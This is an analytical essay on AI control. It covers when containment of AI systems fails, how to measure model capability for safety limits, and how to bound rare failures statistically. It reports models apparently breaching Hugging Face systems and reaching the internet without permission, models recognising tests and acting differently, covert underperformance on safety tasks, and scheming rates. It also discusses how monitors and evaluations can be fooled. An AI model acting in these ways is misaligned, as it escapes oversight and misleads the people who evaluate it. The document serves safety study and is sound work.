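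Some work that looks impossible to check can be checked with enough resources, because reviewers can sometimes verify a result they could never have produced, such as a long mathematical proof. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even then, a procedure can produce the right verdict without controlling what else the system conveys. For example, a reviewer might confirm a true claim but come away with a slanted view of what it means.

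The argument is weakest for work that no reviewer can judge at all. If reviewers vote on whether a system's research plan is harmful, and each is independently right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of 101 reviewers is right about 98 per cent of the time. Reaching the same accuracy takes about 10,500 reviewers if each is right 51 per cent of the time, and about a million if each is right 50.1 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent, the majority is right only half the time, however many reviewers vote.

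The number of reviewers needed grows without limit as their accuracy approaches 50 per cent, so the last case is infinitely expensive in a mathematical sense. Paying for more reviewers can strengthen a weak signal, but it doesn't help there because no reviewer has any signal to add. Extra reviewers also add little if they all share the same misconception.

Some real tasks may be like this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops procedures that let a weak reviewer check a strong system's computation if the reviewer has a description of it. It leaves open how to check work on tasks that nobody knows how to do.

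Expertise is also hard to increase quickly. Catalini and colleagues calculate a reviewer's capacity as experience multiplied by hours, and stress that a company can't immediately make up for missing experience by adding hours. But under the formula, a reviewer with a tenth of an expert's experience could match the expert by working ten times the hours. That may be true of checking invoices, but it is hard to believe of checking an unfamiliar research plan. Catalini and colleagues also expect experts to become scarcer, because AI is taking over the junior work through which people used to gain experience.

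Slow feedback is a mixed case. If a company can hold a plan back until the evidence is in, a ten-year wait is a serious burden, but the company can still check the plan before acting. If the only way to find out whether the plan is harmful is to carry it out, the company can't get the evidence before the harm occurs, even with a larger budget.

Sometimes developers lack a suitable method. OpenAI safety researcher Tomek Korbak, quoted in the AI policy publication Transformer, says that the ability to monitor models' written reasoning "has no good substitute now". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight (procedures for supervising systems more capable than their overseers) in production. Spending on research may well produce such methods, but not necessarily before the next model.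 Time also matters, as *On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues.

The cost limit and the containment limit are the same wherever more spending reliably lowers risk. Elsewhere they differ, because a subsidy or a larger budget would raise the cost limit but not the containment limit, which would stay the same until somebody discovered a better method. A company can always refuse work it can't judge and count the loss as overhead, which would leave only one limit. But that changes the deployment setting, and it doesn't help much if the refused work was the reason for using the system.

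### One shows in the accounts, the other may not

A company usually notices when its safeguards are expensive or delay its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Stricter security for its research systems also brought "great cost and delays". OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and in August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

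OpenAI held those runs back because it wanted stronger evidence that the models were aligned and that its safeguards worked, apparently not because of the computing bill. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring, rather than capability, to increasingly set the pace of AI progress. If that is right, frontier developers will reach the containment limit first. However, the evidence comes from one company, and its 20 per cent figure leaves out staff time and delay.

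Failed containment can go unnoticed for days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own models, and the company connected their activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but was not running them on these tests. It says the monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from investigating the incident to make its monitor better at catching such behaviour.

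There were earlier signs too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the on-call staff let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. So people had noticed individual events without recognising that containment was failing.

Tests before release may also miss such failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company found only when staff used a long-running model internally. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests based on what it learned.

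Even a company that notices every incident may not notice that its risk is too high. In the seven-level example, a company that uses a level-5 system with the present safeguards runs a risk of 1 in 100 a year, ten times its tolerance. It still has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding unacceptable harm for five years (0.99^5), compared with 99.5 per cent for a company exactly at its tolerance. Managers can therefore learn little about whether their risk is too high from five years without such harm. Meanwhile, they see net useful work of 790 a year instead of the 530 they would have had at level 4, so exceeding the containment limit looks like a good decision.

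### From excess cost to failed containment

A system that costs too much to control becomes dangerous if the company keeps it but cuts back the safeguards. It does no harm if the company gives it up, or keeps the safeguards and accepts the loss.

The level-6 system with the better safeguards has a risk of one in 10,000, well within the company's tolerance, but it does slightly less net useful work than a level-5 system. If the company drops the safeguards that make up a third of the overhead, overhead falls from 2,430 to 1,620 and net useful work more than doubles, from 770 to 1,580. If those safeguards had been cutting the risk a hundredfold, the risk rises to one in 100, ten times what the company tolerates. The containment limit is still level 7, because adequate safeguards still exist even though the company has stopped using them.

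Competition makes such cuts more tempting, since a company that bears the full safety tax may lose customers to one that doesn't. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first, and companies could cut safety spending until even winning was barely worth it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This would apply to a containment failure that nobody has noticed.

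In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this pressure with 338 people who played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately, but added to the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

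Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. The opponent's previous move predicted players' choices, but players' general attitude to risk did not. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of the player making an unsafe move in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was only just significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players also bore their own risk, whereas an AI company can impose much of its risk on other people.

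*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result with a theoretical model. Two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both companies race if this risk is low and hold back voluntarily if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible.

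For two companies that start level at the threshold and face a constant risk whenever they are above it, holding back together pays at least as well as racing together if the yearly risk is at least

(1 − *g*) × *a*.

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development, and *a* is the yearly growth in each company's profit when both race. With profit growth of 10 per cent and safety progressing at half the maximum speed of development, the risk has to reach 5 per cent a year, fifty times the tolerance in the seven-level example. The figure is so high because the companies in the model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if companies also considered losses to society.

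The companies in the model also know how large the risk is. A real company that hasn't noticed its containment has failed would think the risk was low, and by the same reasoning would race. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy between companies makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

Companies may also neglect safety for reasons other than rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts: impatience for future profits, risk that falls on others, and the contest itself. A laboratory with no rivals might therefore still spend too little on safety. Researchers quoted in Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally, where no customers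 ask for them.

In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, however, argues that liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. If the company with the trimmed level-6 system were liable for the harm and had to insure against it, and the insurer could see which safeguards it had dropped, its premium would rise to reflect some of the hidden risk. For a harm costing 100,000 in the example's units, raising the yearly risk from one in 10,000 to one in 100 would add 990 to the expected loss, more than the 810 the company saved.

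## Measuring capability on a scale that a limit could use

The examples so far have numbered systems from 1 to 7, but no instrument measures a model's level. A company that wants to stay below the containment limit needs a scale that places more capable systems above less capable ones. Scores have to rise with the abilities that threaten control, such as breaking into computer systems or producing work that overseers can't judge. If several companies are to respect the same limit, a score has to mean the same thing at each of them. The scale also has to resist manipulation. Developers normally want high scores, but a company close to a limit would want low ones, so making scores hard to inflate may not be enough.

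A company only needs to rank systems by capability to decide whether a model is above or below a limit, but to set a safety margin it also needs to know how far apart they are. Suppose the largest recent jump between models was 8 points, and the company stops 8 points short of the limit for that reason. It is then assuming that 8 points means about the same at the top of the scale as it did lower down.

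Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company's models need. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. As methods improve, developers get a more capable model from the same compute, so a fixed limit on operations would allow more capable models every year.

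### How perplexity works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and giving helpful answers. Perplexity measures how well the pretrained model predicts text.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. In Pachocki's view, most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts, so on this view it would track the source of the model's abilities.

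Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The tester repeats this for every token in a text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If the model gave the correct tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

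L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n, and perplexity = e^L.

L is the log-perplexity, also called the cross-entropy loss or just the loss. Suppose a model gives one correct token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08) / 2, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. A model that always split its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

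OpenAI tested 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The table converts the main figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column gives the probability that the model would have to assign to every correct token to produce the same loss.

| Model or forecast | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Equivalent probability |
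|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Further transformative capabilities expected | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

The conversion from log-perplexity to probability depends on the base of the logarithm. In base 2, a log-perplexity of 0.99 would correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, instead of the 37 per cent given by the natural logarithm.

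Small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what models can do. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and another fall of 0.08 would take a model from 0.76 to 0.68. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointing out that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki could link 0.76 to new mathematics only after a model at that level had produced some. If a company waited for the same kind of evidence about which loss its safeguards could no longer handle, it would find out by losing control.

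### The acceleration of 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities, would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

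The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Others suspect that OpenAI didn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An uncorrected change could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but it wouldn't by itself explain an acceleration in 2026, because OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024.

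A different tokenizer can easily change a model's loss by more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, so that the sum of the negative log probabilities is 900 for each. If one tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, the first model has a loss of 0.90 per token and the second a loss of 1.00. Testers could avoid this problem by dividing the sum by the number of characters in the file instead.

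### Comparing loss between companies

In December 2026, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and, according to 机器之心, also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index.

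Nobody can compare the two companies' losses directly, because each company tests its models on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's reply, explains that only the slopes of the curves are comparable. Comparing the slopes still takes some care, since repetitive code leaves a model less room to improve than varied code does.

A shared test would be fairer, but it would have to consist of text that no company had trained on, which is why private code is convenient. An outside body could write and guard a secret test, though it would need access to each company's pretrained models. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the most important thing to watch at first is how perplexity changes within one family of models. That is probably right for a company monitoring its own progress, but a common limit requires everyone to know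 whether models that score 0.70 at different companies are equally capable.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. The difference is larger among OpenAI's models. The table also lists scores on the public index from which Anthropic developed its own.

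| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which was more capable on both indices.

The two indices are not fully independent. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside profile of the research group of that name, Anthropic adopted the group's method and most of its data on models, then added many internal tests. Still, the pattern holds over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in loss despite being almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on the public index. Pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so companies may learn more from loss about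 the newest models than they did about those of 2024 and 2025.

Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with written reasoning, such as solving a hard problem by thinking about it for an hour. Pachocki notes that this reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, because the test records the model's immediate prediction of each token.

Kaplan also warns that companies could shift the figure by changing how they train a model or how they format the test. More code in the training data, for example, should make a model better at predicting code, even if it improves little at anything else. Under a cap, a company might train a model to be slightly worse at predicting the test data but just as capable at everything else.

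A cap on loss alone could also give developers a reason to stop improving pretraining and do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. One reason to agree is that reinforcement learning rewards results, and a model can sometimes get a result in a way its developers would not have wanted. But *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to oversee. A cap on loss might therefore keep more of a model's reasoning visible even while it pushed developers towards reinforcement learning. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

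Mowshowitz similarly argues that perplexity misses "at least half the picture" because it covers only pretraining, and that differences in tokenizers and data make it hard to regulate. Mowshowitz still considers it highly useful and wants every frontier laboratory to publish its perplexity scores.

### When a better average hides a worse model

Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity can rank models in the wrong order. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies models that had to copy strings of zeros and ones. Suppose the string is 999 zeros followed by a one, and the model wrongly writes 1,000 zeros. If the model was certain of the first 999 digits and gave the correct last digit a probability of 1 per cent, its average loss is 4.6 / 1,000, or 0.0046, which is almost perfect.

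Veličković and colleagues proved that such failures are unavoidable for a wide class of language models. If a model copies some string correctly and with certainty however long the string grows, it must copy other strings wrongly while its loss on them approaches zero. Their experiments with a small model and Google's Gemma 3 4B broadly matched this prediction, although the Gemma results were noisy.

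Averaging over a long text is one cause, and confidence is another. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, gets a share *a* of them right and always gives its chosen answer a probability of *c*. Its loss is

L = −*a* × ln(*c*) − (1 − *a*) × ln(1 − *c*).

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time with 80 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.50, while one that is right 90 per cent of the time with 99.9 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.69, because each confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. Ranking by loss would therefore put the less accurate model first. At 99.9 per cent confidence, the second model would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time to match the first model's loss.

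In Veličković and colleagues' experiments, bad choices of this kind came mainly from testing models on data unlike their training data, which is a reason for caution about a test on one company's code. The result doesn't show that OpenAI's ranking is wrong, since one misleading score is little evidence of how often scores mislead. The averaging problem is more worrying for control, because a serious flaw in a program may depend on a handful of tokens among many thousands. A model could therefore become much better at spotting such flaws while its average loss hardly changed.

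### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another approach is to test finished models on many tasks and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with a method that psychologists use for intelligence tests. For a model of capability C and a benchmark (a standard test) of difficulty D, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates C for every model and D and α for every benchmark together, choosing the values that best fit all the known results.

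Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.2. A model at 160 scores 50 per cent, a model at 170 scores 88 per cent, and a model at 180 scores 98 per cent. The benchmark separates the first two models well but barely separates models above 180, which need a new, harder benchmark. Because the benchmarks overlap, one scale can cover models from several years, even if no single test could challenge them all.

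Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. A score has no meaning by itself, and the scale has no maximum. According to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. The highest score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

A limit on this index would need to separate models that are only 8 points apart. GPT-5.6 Sol has 161 points and failed every run of the Zero Energy test, while GPT-6 Astra has 8 points more and succeeded in every completed run. At the usual rate of progress, 8 points takes about seven months. The 90 per cent confidence interval for GPT-5.6 Sol alone runs from 158.7 to 164.4, a width of 5.7 points, which is most of the 8-point gap between the two models.

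A model's score can also change without anyone testing the model again, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive. For example, one of its analyses puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1 points and another at 154.0. A regulator who set a limit at 170 points would have to specify a version of the index, or the limit could move by a point without anyone deciding to move it.

Index scores are much easier to compare between companies than loss, because every company's models are tested on many of the same benchmarks. But the index covers only models with at least four benchmark results, and outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps private. Anthropic's November model, for instance, has a score only on Anthropic's version of the index.

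Developers can train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Under a limit, developers would be tempted to make a model look less capable by submitting it with clumsy prompts or poor tools and reporting the low score. An evaluator would therefore have to look for the model's best performance, with the developer's help but without relying on it. Scores may understate capability even when the developer is sincere. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) found that a model can perform below its ability without saying so.

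### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures capability in a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. Managers can picture a 12-hour job, but they may not know what 155 points mean. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of that length in about half of its attempts. The time horizon is also more relevant to control than loss is, because an agent that can complete longer tasks can do more before anyone checks on it.

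A 50 per cent success rate is a natural standard for comparing models, but a lax one for judging danger. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks, would then complete a 120-hour task in about 9 per cent of its attempts and a 1,200-hour task in about 1 per cent. Few companies would find either rate reassuring if the task were to defeat their safeguards.

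When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady gains on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon. At that rate, a jump of 8 points, like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, would correspond to roughly a threefold increase in time horizon. To leave a safety margin for a jump of that size, a company should subtract 8 points from its estimated limit if it uses the index, or divide the limit by three if it uses the time horizon.

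Relying heavily on that rule of thumb would be a mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 has 155 points on the index and Claude Fable 5.2 has 174. If the relationship still held, Fable 5.2 would have a time horizon of about 170 hours, or four working weeks. To check that figure, testers would need tasks that take skilled people a month, and would have to pay several people to do each one. This is one reason to expect time horizons to become harder to measure as models approach a limit, and Kinniment and colleagues report that measurement is getting harder.

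The measures also differ on when progress sped up. On Epoch AI's index, growth became 90 per cent faster in April 2024, and on METR's time horizon it became 40 per cent faster that October. Both changes came around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss showed no comparable change until February 2026, so a company that tracked only its loss would have missed the earlier acceleration.

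Agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers testers can check. Such tasks are also the easiest to use in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks where correctness is hard to verify. Overseers most need to know how capable a model is on those hard-to-verify tasks.

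### One number or several

Epoch AI in effect tested its own index when it gave six recent models tasks from its staff's everyday work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but on these tasks Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, measured against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task.

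One organisation's research tasks are a small and unusual sample, so the 17-point difference may not hold at another organisation. But it shows that two models with the same general score can differ a great deal in a particular job. If a company had found that its safeguards could control Fable 5.2 in some setting, it could not assume the same for GPT-6.2 Astra because the index gave them equal scores, or vice versa. Some of the weaknesses Epoch AI found also matter for oversight. For example, the models preferred their own output to better human work, which would be a flaw in an automated reviewer.

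A single number is still informative when the differences between models are large. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is why an index can summarise them. A model with 174 points clearly requires stronger safeguards than one with 130, even without a detailed profile of each. A single number is also easier to negotiate, because companies don't have to settle which abilities are dangerous.

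A general capability score is least reliable close to the limit, where a company has to know whether a particular barrier will hold. Abilities don't always rise together. In Irregular's evaluation, GPT-6 Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking systems but scored almost the same for evasion. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. It publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

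Anthropic also intends to track several measures. Mowshowitz had complained that the company preferred capability tests to perplexity without naming a concrete alternative. A few days later, Kaplan replied and proposed tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI accelerates AI research. These measures are more closely related than loss to the ways control can fail. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, and to keep helping outside evaluators who audit developers. According to oaoage, Kaplan also concedes that the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, and that there is no solid science of alignment yet.

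Each ability in a profile gets fewer tests than the whole, so its score is less certain. Epoch AI calculates a separate score for mathematics or software engineering only if a model scores between 5 and 95 per cent on at least two benchmarks in that field, because the results would otherwise be too noisy. More thresholds also mean more false alarms. If a company checks ten abilities, and each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting a safe model over its threshold, about 40 per cent of safe models will fail at least one check (1 − 0.95^10). The company could raise every threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more dangerous models.

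A company could use a general score, which is inexpensive to measure and fairly stable, to decide when a new model is different enough to need thorough testing, and then use the profile to decide whether the safeguards in a given setting are sufficient. It could measure pretraining loss even earlier, before reinforcement learning begins, and use it to prepare containment for the model it expects to have. The first two measures would still miss a narrow system that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, so the company would have to test every model for that ability, however low its general score.

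## Measuring whether control holds and what it costs

A model's capability score does not show whether anyone can control the model. To place the containment limit on the capability scale, a company has to run models with different scores under its best safeguards and estimate the residual risk of each. To place the cost limit, it also has to compare the work it gets from these models with the work it could get in other ways. The risk is harder to estimate than the cost, because the failures that matter most should be too rare to count.

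### What a clean record shows

Suppose a company runs *n* independent tests with the safeguards on and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

After *n* tests without a failure, the company can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. For 3,000 tests, that limit is one in a thousand. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure.

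One in a thousand is not reassuring for a busy system, because if the company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, they could still fail up to a thousand times a day. A rate of one in a million would still mean about one failure a day, and the company would need 3 million tests without a failure to establish that rate. By the same rule, a company that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm each year would need 30,000 years' worth of harmless use to show that it was within its tolerance.

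The bound can also make a system look worse than it is. After 100 clean tests, the bound is 3 per cent, even if the true rate is zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers the same rule in drug regulation, notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. A high bound after a few tests therefore shows only that the company has little evidence.

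Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean test record should change a regulator's estimate of a system's failure rate. Suppose the system fails either once in 1,000 tests or once in 2,000, and the regulator considers both rates equally likely. After 520 clean tests, the regulator should still give the higher rate a probability of about 44 per cent. If the possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same record would reduce that probability to about 7 per cent. Tests of ordinary size can therefore settle questions about common failures but provide almost no evidence about rare ones.

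Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. In one of Kaur's examples, a method of attack has a 90 per cent chance of causing a failure in an unsafe system and a 10 per cent chance in a safe one. If one attack causes no failure, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary tests at the one-in-1,000 rate. These percentages are illustrative. To use the calculation, testers would need to know how often their method works on systems that are unsafe in ways nobody has discovered.

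A company can also get a clean record by repeating its tests until a batch shows no failures. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, a batch of 3,000 tests has about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. A company that makes a trivial change after each failed batch and retests has a 64 per cent chance of at least one clean batch in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20), so reporting only the last batch would be misleading.

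*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before. The bound remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can keep testing until it is low enough. The basic method assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real ones, although an extension allows for known differences. The bound leaves out familiar failures, on the grounds that developers can fix them or plan for them, but any they can't fix still add to the residual risk.

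### When a system behaves differently under test

All these calculations assume that a system fails as often in tests as in use. Suppose instead that it never fails when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share *w* of them. Only *n*(1 − *w*) tests then provide any information, and the bound becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *w*)).

If the system recognises 26 per cent of 3,000 tests, the bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 740. If it recognises 99 per cent, the bound is one in 10. If it recognises every test, there is no bound, and more tests of the same recognisable kind would not help.

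*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic examined a model's internal activity and found signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of a test for destructive behaviour, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does, so these figures don't show how far the test results were wrong.

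Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how misleading test results could be. A model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, below a limit of 10 per cent. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, the real rate is 25 per cent. They also prove that an average score cannot reveal such a difference. One model might pass every time in test-like conditions and never in ordinary ones, while another passes half the time in both. Both would average 50 per cent over an equal mix of conditions. To tell them apart, testers have to run the same tasks in both conditions and compare the results.

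The evidence that models recognise tests is clearer than the evidence that recognising them changes behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. But the episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. Testers also can't measure recognition just by counting how often a model mentions being tested, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

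Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations between users and earlier OpenAI models, removed the last answer and had a new model write its own. They could then count the failures and predict how often each kind would occur after release. In these simulations, the new models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use.

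Predictions for three releases were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting a form of cheating that Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. In the seven-level example, where risk rises tenfold with each level, a 21-fold underestimate would put the containment limit about 1.3 levels too high.

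*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses failures too rare to appear in any sample. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a failure, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to the much larger number that users will send. This needs far fewer tests than counting failures, but it assumes that future queries will resemble past ones. A system with bad aims might wait for an opportunity that no past query offered.

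Because control assumes the system has bad aims, a company can test its safeguards without waiting for the system to misbehave. It can have testers, or the system itself, try to cause harm and count how many attempts the safeguards miss. If the safeguards stop 300 varied attempts out of 300, the miss rate is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is a more demanding test than 300 ordinary tasks, but the result holds only if the attempts are as good as those the system would make if it were really trying. Human testers may be less skilled than the system, and the system may secretly underperform, as OpenAI found in safety research.

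### Oversight across a capability gap

A company that knows how oversight weakens as AI systems become more capable could estimate the capability level at which oversight will fail before building a system that reaches it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this weakening by having language models play four games in which one side acted as an overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight.

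They scored both sides with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn results into a measure of strength. If the overseer has a rating of E_G and its opponent has a rating of E_H, the overseer's probability of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

An overseer wins half its games against an equally rated opponent and about 9 per cent against one rated 400 points higher. Each model received separate ratings as overseer and opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on models' answers. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it had mastered the game.

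The table gives their estimates of how often oversight succeeds when the strongest system's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
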